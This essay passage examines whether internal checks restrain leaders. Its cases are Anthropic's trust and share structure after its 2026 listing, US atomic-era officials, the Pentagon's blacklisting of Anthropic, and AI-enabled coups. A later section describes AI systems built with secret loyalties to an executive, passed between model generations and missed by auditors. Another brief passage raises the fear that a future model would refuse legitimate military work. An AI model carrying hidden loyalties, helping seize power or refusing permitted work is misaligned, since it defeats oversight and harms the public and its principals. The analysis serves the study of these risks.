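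Anthropic added two more groups of voters when it sold shares to the public that November. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders gets a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters.

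One of those matters affects the trust directly. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that one of the trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. If the trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to an employee vote. The trust can therefore freely choose only three directors, the same number as the founders, and the employees may decide who casts the deciding vote.

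Most of the founders must agree on how to use their share of the votes. Otherwise, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The founders lose this share once their group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. If only three founders were left, any two of them could control a majority of the general votes.

### A release the trustees oppose

Suppose the chief executive decides on a Monday to release a new model that Friday, and the trustees think its safeguards are too weak. They cannot forbid the release themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They could still take the steps below. The times are rough estimates, not deadlines from Anthropic's rules.

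| Step | What could go wrong | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The trustees advise against the release | The chief executive ignores them | Same day |
| The trust's directors seek a board vote for a delay | The directors disagree with the trustees, or an empty seat leaves a tie | One to three days |
| The trust replaces directors who voted against a delay | It has no replacements ready | Days, or months if it has to search |
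| The trust replaces the designated director | The board's committee refuses, and the employees vote | Perhaps several weeks |
| The new board withdraws the model or dismisses the chief executive | Staff refuse to cooperate | Days after the board changes |

If all four of the trust's directors agree with the trustees, those directors can order a delay before Friday. If all four side with the chief executive, the trustees will probably be too late. The trustees can freely replace three of them, which would give three votes for a delay and leave three directors whom the founders elected. The designated director then decides, and the employees may have to decide whether that director stays. Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and this is one way they could do it.

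After a late victory, Anthropic could still stop offering the model to customers, but it could not undo harm the model had already caused. The trustees would have more trouble with a model that Anthropic used only internally, because they might not hear of it until staff depended on it.

The rules may be less clear in practice than they look in a table. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board.

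### The promise to pause

Anthropic's best-known restraint was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, a promise that tied the training of more powerful models to safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the policy's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fall behind. One critic says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like Ulysses, who had himself tied to a mast before he heard the sirens.

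In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that such promises made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for reducing them.

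The policy required the board to consult the trust before approving changes, but it gave the trustees no vote. The directors they had appointed did not yet make up a majority of the board. No objection from a trustee or director is publicly known.

Anthropic's argument is serious, since a pause by one company does little good if its rivals overtake it. But the people bound by the promise could also change it, and they did so when keeping it might have meant falling behind. Something similar but more severe may have happened in China, where fear of a crisis helped persuade the elite to give up rules that protected them.

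The new policy kept only a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This promise would matter if Anthropic gained a decisive lead, because it could no longer say that a rival would overtake it. However, the company's own leaders would judge whether both conditions held, and the board could rewrite the promise before then. They also have a reason to keep going. By Mowshowitz's reading of the share prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Amodei has proposed legislation that would instead impose delays on every leading developer.

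### Going public

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale. The buyers included its suppliers. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, and the chip company Broadcom bought about $1 billion.

New shareholders cannot force Anthropic to put profits first, because the founders outvote them. Its status as a public benefit corporation also gives its directors legal room to refuse a profitable deal. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), contrasts this with Twitter, whose directors could hardly turn down Elon Musk's generous offer even if they thought he would run the company badly.

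Financial pressure is more likely to come from inside. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, although all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. Employees may vote on the designated director, and many own shares. At OpenAI, staff who were about to sell their shares helped defeat the board. If the trust delayed a profitable model, Anthropic's employees could see the effect on their savings in the daily share price.

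Amodei defended the company's safety record in October, a few weeks before the listing. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies controlled from China. Anthropic's leaders also kept limits on military use of Claude during their dispute with the Pentagon. These decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for its principles, but they are weaker evidence about the trust, because the chief executive restrained the company without anyone having to restrain him.

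### DeepMind and Meta

The founders of DeepMind, a British AI company, asked for independence after selling it. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and agreed to an ethics board, but never named its members. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, possibly one like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, as Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal that May.

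DeepMind's researchers could have left, but the company depended on Google's money. In 2019 Google's parent company forgave £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. Google needed to offer something in 2014 to get DeepMind, but by 2021 it owned the company and had little to gain by giving up control. This fits Myerson's argument that leaders accept a council most readily while they still need supporters.

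Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes at Meta, Facebook's owner, with roughly an eighth of the shares, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Outside shareholders have repeatedly backed proposals to give every share one vote, but his votes have defeated them. Meta's directors can advise Zuckerberg or resign, but he can replace any of them. In Boix and Svolik's terms, he is a ruler no rebellion can remove, at least under the company's own rules. Anthropic's founders have less control, because they must agree with each other and can elect only three directors.

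### Whether the trust restrains anyone

The trust is not publicly known to have blocked or changed any decision at Anthropic. Its defenders can reasonably reply that a good check seldom needs to be used. A chief executive who expects four directors to reject a plan may never propose it. In Boix and Svolik's model, allies likewise restrain a ruler without having to rebel.

The public record would look the same if the trust had no power. Scholars of Japan had the same problem in judging whether officials or politicians were in charge. Anthropic's restraint over Mythos could be due to the trust, or the company's leaders might have shown the same restraint without it.

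Trustees who did use their power might not keep it for long. The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's had an independent board to protect its social mission, and in 2021 the company announced it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Several American states withdrew pension money from its owner, Unilever. Jesse Fried, a law professor, told Fortune (2026) that the arrangement was "ill-considered" because board members could do great damage and were hard to remove. In 2022, Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company over the board's objections.

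Better evidence about Anthropic's trust would come from proposals that never reached the public. If executives dropped or rewrote plans because they expected the trustees to object, early drafts and internal messages should show it. Witnesses could also describe such cases under oath, as Sutskever did for OpenAI. If fear of the trust's majority restrained the executives, they should have proposed riskier plans after May 2026, when an empty board seat ended that majority. A refusal by the trust's directors at a cost to the company would be more convincing still, especially if they delayed a model that the founders wanted to release and the staff then accepted the decision.

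## The US government: independent officials under the atomic monopoly and the AI lead

For four years after July 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs. This was probably the closest any state has come to a decisive lead, and the country kept a large advantage for several more years. Throughout this time, its officials argued about who should control the weapon and whether to build a bigger one, and the law protected some of them from dismissal. In 2026, American companies had the strongest AI, and the president was gaining the power to dismiss many more officials.

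### Who held the bombs

In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission on which serving officers could sit. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb went to Washington to lobby against it because they feared military control and heavy secrecy. President Truman's budget officials objected that the commission would be too independent of him. Senator Brien McMahon proposed a civilian commission instead, and his bill became the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946. The armed forces got only a committee that the commission had to consult.

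The Act gave the bombs and the factories to an Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time civilians. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The commission could keep weapons from the armed forces, but it had no right to refuse if the president ordered it to hand them over, which he could do whenever he thought it necessary.

In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked President Truman to give the armed forces custody of the atomic bombs. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued against it, and Truman agreed with Lilienthal. According to Forrestal's diary, Truman did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. This checked the military, but Truman wanted to keep the decision for himself, so it's weak evidence that officials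 could restrain him. In April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman transferred nine complete bombs to the Air Force, and the commission did not stop him. By the end of the 1950s, the armed forces held most of the stockpile.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. The commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

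All eight advisers who met that October opposed a crash programme. They pointed out that nobody knew how to make the weapon work and that making it would use up reactor capacity needed for ordinary atomic bombs. Six of them wrote that the United States should never build it, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to renounce it as well. Three of the five commissioners also opposed going ahead.

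Lewis Strauss, one of the two commissioners in favour, argued that the Soviet Union would probably build the weapon whatever the United States did. Truman put the question to Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defense, who met him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, was told that they could, and ordered the work to continue.

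The advisers delayed the decision by about three months. They probably delayed the hydrogen bomb itself by less, since the design its supporters had in mind in 1949 would not have worked. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in early 1951, and the United States tested it in November 1952. The advisers may have had more effect on the rest of the arsenal. They recommended more atomic bombs and smaller ones for the battlefield, and the government built both, although the armed forces wanted them too.

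Oppenheimer left the advisory committee in 1952 but kept his access to secrets as a consultant. In December 1953 President Eisenhower suspended that access after a former congressional aide accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet agent. A review board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commission, by then under Strauss, upheld the result four to one in June 1954. The majority relied on his character and communist associations rather than his opinions, and he had in fact lied to security officers during the war.

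Oppenheimer's clearance would have expired the next day anyway, so the vote did little to protect secrets, but it badly discredited him. The FBI had recorded his conversations with his lawyers and passed them to Strauss. The US energy secretary vacated the decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair. Congress had protected the commissioners from dismissal so that they could use their own judgment, but four of them voted to punish the government's best-known dissenting adviser.

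### Why the United States did not exploit its monopoly

No president ordered an attack on the Soviet Union, so none of these officials had to stop one. Part of the reason is that the United States had few bombs, and the early ones took a team of 39 people more than two days to assemble. It had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948.

In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the existing war plan's atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender. Its army could still overrun western Europe, and stopping it would have taken a much larger American army than Truman was willing to pay for before the Korean War.

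Public opinion also mattered. NSC-68, a secret strategy paper from April 1950, rejected preventive war partly because a surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans". When General Orvil Anderson talked to a reporter that year about bombing Soviet atomic sites, the Air Force suspended him from his command.

It is therefore hard to credit internal pluralism with much of the American restraint. The shortage of bombs may also have no counterpart in AI, since software is easy to copy once developed, although running many copies still takes a lot of computing power. And the United States lacked a decisive lead in 1948, since it apparently could not defeat the Soviet Union without sacrifices it was unwilling to make.

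The civilian commission did not reliably protect outsiders from its own work either. It made the weapons and also judged whether testing them was safe. From 1951 it exploded bombs in Nevada, upwind of small towns, and in March 1954 fallout from a Pacific test reached more than 200 people in the Marshall Islands.

### Officials lose protection

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal departments. The Inspector General Act lets a president remove them but requires 30 days' notice to Congress, with detailed reasons for each removal. Trump gave no notice. In September, a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that he had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate the inspectors because he could give notice and dismiss them again.

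Trump had also signed an executive order on his first day that made it easier to dismiss career officials whose jobs influence policy. The order does not require them to support the president personally, but it allows their dismissal if they fail to implement his policies faithfully. The government's personnel office estimated that the change would affect about 50,000 people, or 2% of the federal civilian workforce, and issued a final rule in February 2026.

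The largest change came from the courts. Since 1935, a precedent called *Humphrey's Executor* had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal without cause. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, and she sued. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled the precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* concludes that the ruling probably also removes protection from the heads of similar agencies that can bring cases in federal court, issue binding regulations and decide disputes.

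Some exceptions remain. Chief Justice John Roberts named the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, the central bank, as examples of offices that do not necessarily hold executive power (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). In a narrower decision the same day, the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's dismissal of a Federal Reserve governor because the administration had not let her argue her case (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026).

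The Atomic Energy Commission of 1946 would probably not qualify for an exception, because it ran factories and issued binding rules. If Congress created a similar commission for AI today, the president could presumably dismiss its members at will. In June 2025, before the ruling, the president dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the old commission's role of regulating reactors.

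### Who can examine the government's own AI

Federal agencies are using much more AI. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* reports that their combined public inventory listed 3,611 uses in April 2026, 1,818 of them deployed or in pilot projects. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to list theirs, so the inventory leaves out many of the uses most relevant to concentrated power. Several bodies could still investigate these unlisted uses.

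| Body | Who can remove its members | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | The president, after notice to Congress | They can recommend changes but not order them |
| Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress | Congress | It depends on agencies for records |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism | The president, in practice | It lost its quorum when Trump dismissed three members in January 2025 |
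| Congressional committees | Congress and the voters | The majority party usually controls subpoenas |
| Federal courts | Congress, by impeachment | Someone with a legal right to sue has to bring a case |

The bodies that Trump cannot dismiss are all outside the executive branch, and they know less about what agencies are doing than officials inside it do. A judge, for example, usually learns of an improper use of AI only if someone affected by it finds out first. The United States gives its internal investigators less protection, at least on paper, than Singapore gives the director of its corruption bureau.

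### What the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted

A company that supplies the government's AI might notice what officials miss and refuse to take part. Anthropic tested this in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

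That autumn the department asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about citizens, and that Claude was not reliable enough to select and attack targets by itself. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept the two bans.

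The department did not want a company to decide what the armed forces could do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, later said that Anthropic had suggested officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A commander would understandably object to that during an operation. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned how a contractor used Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department before the deadline that the company did not object to that use.

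On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might compromise government systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Carrying out both threats would have meant treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

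Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with six months for departments such as Defense to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Agencies began cutting off Claude the same day. None of the officials in the court's account refused or asked whether the order was lawful.

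### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the government under two laws in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | First law (Section 3252) | Second law (2018 supply chain act) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a security system | Any person may sabotage or manipulate a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
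| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given it no chance to respond first. The department's rationale was a four-page memo that Michael finished after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but the evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the department had installed it. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin struck down the designation and the wider bans. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

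The Washington court dealt with a broader definition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not switch Claude off, but it shaped how each new version behaved, and the department would need new versions. The court thought the department could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse legitimate work. It also held that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its opinions on AI regulation.

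Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deception and sabotage and did not apply to a company that openly enforced limits in its contract. In her view, under the majority's ruling, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

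The majority is right that a department at war should not have to wait for proof before dropping a supplier it distrusts, and nobody disputed that the department could choose another. But every AI developer shapes how its next model behaves, so on the majority's reading a defense secretary could probably apply the label to any of them after a disagreement over terms. Anthropic's petition of 13 October similarly objects to "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

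The petition is for a rehearing by all of the court's active judges. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argues that they will probably rehear the case, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

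### Whether a supplier can restrain a state

Anthropic kept its own models out of uses it opposed, but the department could still get other companies' models without those limits. Michael told reporters that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other suppliers by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He praised OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, and called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. Like the LDP after Komeito left, the department found another partner. It also moved faster than the courts, which took six to seven months to rule.

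A supplier that refuses the government therefore has the most leverage when no rival has an equally good product. The government's own behaviour supports this. In April, while the government was defending the blacklist in court, the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. White House officials also met Amodei that month to discuss working together on the model. A company with a decisive lead would have much more leverage than Anthropic had in February.

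The state would then also have a stronger motive to take control of the company. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows how a takeover might start, and a court that gave the military so much latitude over an optional supplier might give it even more over an indispensable one. If the company won instead, its unelected leaders would have power over the armed forces.

Even an accepted limit would have been hard to enforce. Anthropic's restrictions existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them on the department's systems. It could not see what officials asked Claude to do, so it would have learned of a violation only from a whistleblower or a contractor willing to talk. A supplier could train a model to refuse certain requests, which needs no monitoring, but the Washington court accepted that this kind of influence over future versions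 was a risk.

The punishment may deter the next company from resisting. Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, at least ten times the most it could have earned from the $200 million agreement. In Boix and Svolik's terms, the government made the consequences of a failed rebellion worse for every supplier who was watching. But some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting it.

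The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that a supplier should not have this power at all. It says a company may decline the government's business but should not become embedded in military systems and then keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a strong objection to companies that want to approve individual missions. It is weaker against a published limit that the customer can read before signing, as the department did with Anthropic's earlier terms. Suppliers often attach conditions to what they sell, and Congress can override those conditions by law if it thinks they endanger the country.

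### A president without friction

The disputes so far involved officials and companies that could at least slow a president down. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, thinks AI could remove much of this resistance. His October 2025 lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the presidency. An abstract from the Law and Technology Workshop (2025) lists new emergency powers to deal with AI crises, near-perfect automated enforcement of the law, AI propaganda and weaker oversight of national security. The fifth is direct control over the executive branch.

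American lawyers have long argued about the "unitary executive", the theory that the Constitution gives the president control of everything the executive branch does. Rozenshtein claims that the real constraint on that control "has always been practical, not constitutional" (quoted in DiNapoli 2026, a response to the lecture).

Suppose a department decides 200,000 permit applications a year, and the president's staff have time to read 200 of the decisions. An official who disagrees with the president's policy can interpret it narrowly or delay difficult cases, and the White House will probably never notice. An AI system given the president's priorities could read all 200,000 decisions, flag the ones that depart from those priorities, and name the officials responsible. It could also draft the decisions itself.

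This would make the *Slaughter* ruling and the new civil-service rules more powerful. The law now lets a president dismiss more officials for resisting, and AI could help him identify them. In an interview with Executive Functions, Rozenshtein stressed that he meant AI in the next three to five years, not superintelligence. A state would not need a decisive lead over its rivals for this to happen. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect AI to enter the federal workforce eventually, under this president or a future one.

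The argument is a forecast, and the government's experience in 2026 is some reason to doubt its timing. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home would have taken four hours on government systems, which did not yet allow AI agents or access to email. Departments also keep their records in incompatible forms, and an AI system can misread an official's reasons. But these obstacles are technical, and the administration is trying to remove them.

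The main reply to Rozenshtein is that a president ought to control officials because voters elect the president, not the official who quietly buries a file. Roberts relied on this argument in *Slaughter*, writing that officials must be removable so that they answer to the president "and the President to the people" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*). J. Edgar Hoover's 48 years running the FBI offer some historical support. Presidents were reluctant to dismiss him, and he used his independence to spy on politicians, civil rights leaders and Oppenheimer.

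The reply is strongest for policy. If voters elect a president who promises faster permits, an official who opposes the idea has no good claim to block it. The reply is weaker for investigations of the president and his staff, because voters can hold a president responsible only for what they find out. An inspector general who reports that a department used AI to monitor the president's critics does not overrule the voters, and may give them information they need at the next election.

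*Slaughter* makes this distinction hard to write into law, since investigating and prosecuting are executive powers. Congress could put more investigators in its own branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, where the president could not dismiss them. They could report their findings but could not order an agency to stop, and they would still need the agencies' records. Under *Slaughter*, Congress may create agencies to help with its own functions, but a majority that supports the president has little reason to create one that investigates him.

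## What changes when AI systems replace staff, officials and soldiers

Every leader in the earlier cases needed other people to carry out their orders. When China's leaders ordered troops into Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army group against the protesters. He went to prison, other officers took over, and the operation went ahead, but it would have failed if most commanders and soldiers had also refused.

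AI may end leaders' need for subordinates, which is the strongest argument against relying on internal pluralism. Factions, trusts and independent officials can restrain a leader who depends on the people involved, but a leader whose AI systems write the software, decide the permits and fly the drones could carry on without any of them. The histories of Japan and Mexico would then apply only to periods when leaders needed subordinates.

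### Three ways to do without allies

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three risk factors for a coup carried out with AI. All three depend on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025.

The first is an AI system's singular loyalty to one person or small group. A leader might ask for such a system without planning to seize power. In one of the report's scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want to add ethical limits, but managers win by arguing that these would reduce productivity. In another scenario, an army rushes to buy robots that should obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict.

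A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. In 2025, Davidson and his colleagues thought that building a secret loyalty into a prominent model would take so much technical work that others would notice. But a chief executive with an automated research staff would not need human help. One generation of AI systems could pass the loyalty to the next, including systems that the company later sold to governments. Auditors might miss it because their own AI was weaker, or because the company gave them too little access to the model and its training data.

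Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most powerful capabilities, for example in strategic planning or hacking. Rising costs and faster progress can narrow access by leaving fewer companies at the frontier. Access can also narrow inside a company. Today, researchers need the best models for their work, so the company has to let many people use them. Once AI does the research, the company no longer has to do this, and the danger of theft or misuse gives it a reason to restrict access. Executives could exempt themselves by arguing that unmonitored access makes them more productive. The remaining staff would then lose their leverage and no longer know what the models can do.

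These risks reinforce one another. A chief executive could order openly obedient AI researchers to build secret loyalties into the company's products, and few humans would be in a position to notice.

An aspiring dictator would not have to automate a whole army. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some of which took only a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed out. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, which resembles Myerson's view that a leader's power rests on shared expectations. Other soldiers' expectations would not affect how an automated battalion acted unless its makers had trained it to consider them.

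### Checks that survive on paper

Hadshar thinks most people could also lose their power gradually, without a coup. She told 80,000 Hours that labour gives ordinary people leverage because they can withhold it and nobody can easily seize it. A general strike hurts a government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work, but it would do the government little harm if AI did nearly all valuable work.

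She imagines a future United States in which elections continue. Parties choose candidates with the help of AI systems from large technology companies, so the candidates tend to be people the companies like. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who promises the most generous payments wins. Voters are getting richer and don't object. A small group decides foreign policy and what the country invests in.

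Hadshar compares governments that rely on AI to governments that rely on oil. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Of these, only Norway has a healthy democracy, and there are two possible explanations that fit the evidence. If Norway's democracy survived because its institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived, other established democracies may also withstand AI. If it survived because Norway depended less on oil, there is less reason for optimism, since AI could eventually provide almost all of a government's revenue.

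The argument also applies to armies. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) points out that capable robots would break the link between a country's military power and its population, leaving elites with less reason to support reforms such as public education. The paper treats this as an extreme possibility rather than a forecast. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews explanations for the rise of democracy and concludes that automating labour threatens democracy more than automating the military does.

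Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that democracies already let retired and unemployed people vote. Many citizens believe that everyone deserves a say, whatever they produce. Hadshar replied that most of the world's people don't live in democracies, and that beliefs could change quickly once AI produces much of what people read. Mexico under the PRI supports her more general point, because it kept its Congress, courts and elections for decades while the president dominated them all.

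Hadshar notes in *New 80k problem profile* that it would be difficult for one person to take charge without a power grab, but that the early stage of a power grab may look like the gradual erosion of checks and balances. This could happen in a company, where the directors might still meet and vote every month after the chief executive's AI systems had begun to write all the reports the directors relied on.

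### A laboratory of 1,000 people

In Boix and Svolik's formula, the fraction of allies who must defect rises with $\lambda$, the ruler's own share of power. AI workers who obey only the ruler add to that share.

A hypothetical laboratory has 1,000 staff, and running it requires control of 60% of the essential work. The chief executive personally does 10% of the essential work, and the staff do the rest until AI takes over part of their share.

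| Work done by AI | Leader's share ($\lambda$) | Staff's share | Allies the leader needs | Allies who must defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.9 | 556 | 222 (40%) |
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 429 | 286 (67%) |
| 60% | 0.7 | 0.3 | None | No number is enough |

Before automation, the chief executive needs 556 employees to supply another 50% of the work. A challenger supported by the other 444 controls 40% of the work and must win over 222 of the chief executive's allies to reach 60%. Once AI does a fifth of the work, each employee does a smaller share. The chief executive then needs only 429 allies, and the challenger must win over 286 of them.

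When AI does 60% of the work, all 1,000 people can walk out and the laboratory keeps running. Nobody has lost a job by this point, so tracking the number of staff would not reveal the change. At an intermediate stage, when AI does 30% to 50% of the work, the staff can shut the laboratory down by leaving, but they can't run it under different leadership.

The example equates power with share of the work and assumes that all employees have equal power. In a real company, three engineers who control the access keys may matter more than 300 others. The example also leaves out the courts, the police and the company that owns the data centre, any of which might stop the chief executive from outside.

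The most important assumption is that the AI obeys only the chief executive. If it obeyed the board, whoever controlled the board would control its 60%. If it refused to take part in an illegitimate seizure of power, the chief executive and all 1,000 staff would have only 40%, too little to go ahead. Heavy automation could therefore remove the internal check on a leader or make it stronger than it has ever been.

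### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's researchers were also relying heavily on AI agents by that summer.

The 80% figure is not a value for $\lambda$, because writing code is only part of running an AI company, and people still choose the research directions and decide what to release. Claude also doesn't answer only to Anthropic's chief executive. Applying the formula requires knowing how long a company could keep going if its staff left, and nobody has had a chance to find out since OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023.

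The companies have not yet used AI to shrink their workforces. OpenAI had several thousand employees by 2026, far more than at the time of the revolt. When AI makes each researcher more productive, hiring more of them can become worthwhile, at least until AI can do the whole job. But a company can grow while its employees lose power, as happens in the invented laboratory.

### The letter of July 2026

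On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that automated research might speed up AI progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that progress. By early August, the statement had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026).

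In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board gave in. The AI workers who signed an open letter in 2026 made no threats and did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Several of their bosses signed too, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI endorsed the letter's aim in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter is therefore weak evidence that employees can restrain their leaders, because their leaders agreed with them on this point.

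The leaders soon went further than the letter had. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, all backed Amodei within nine hours. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But by early December there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

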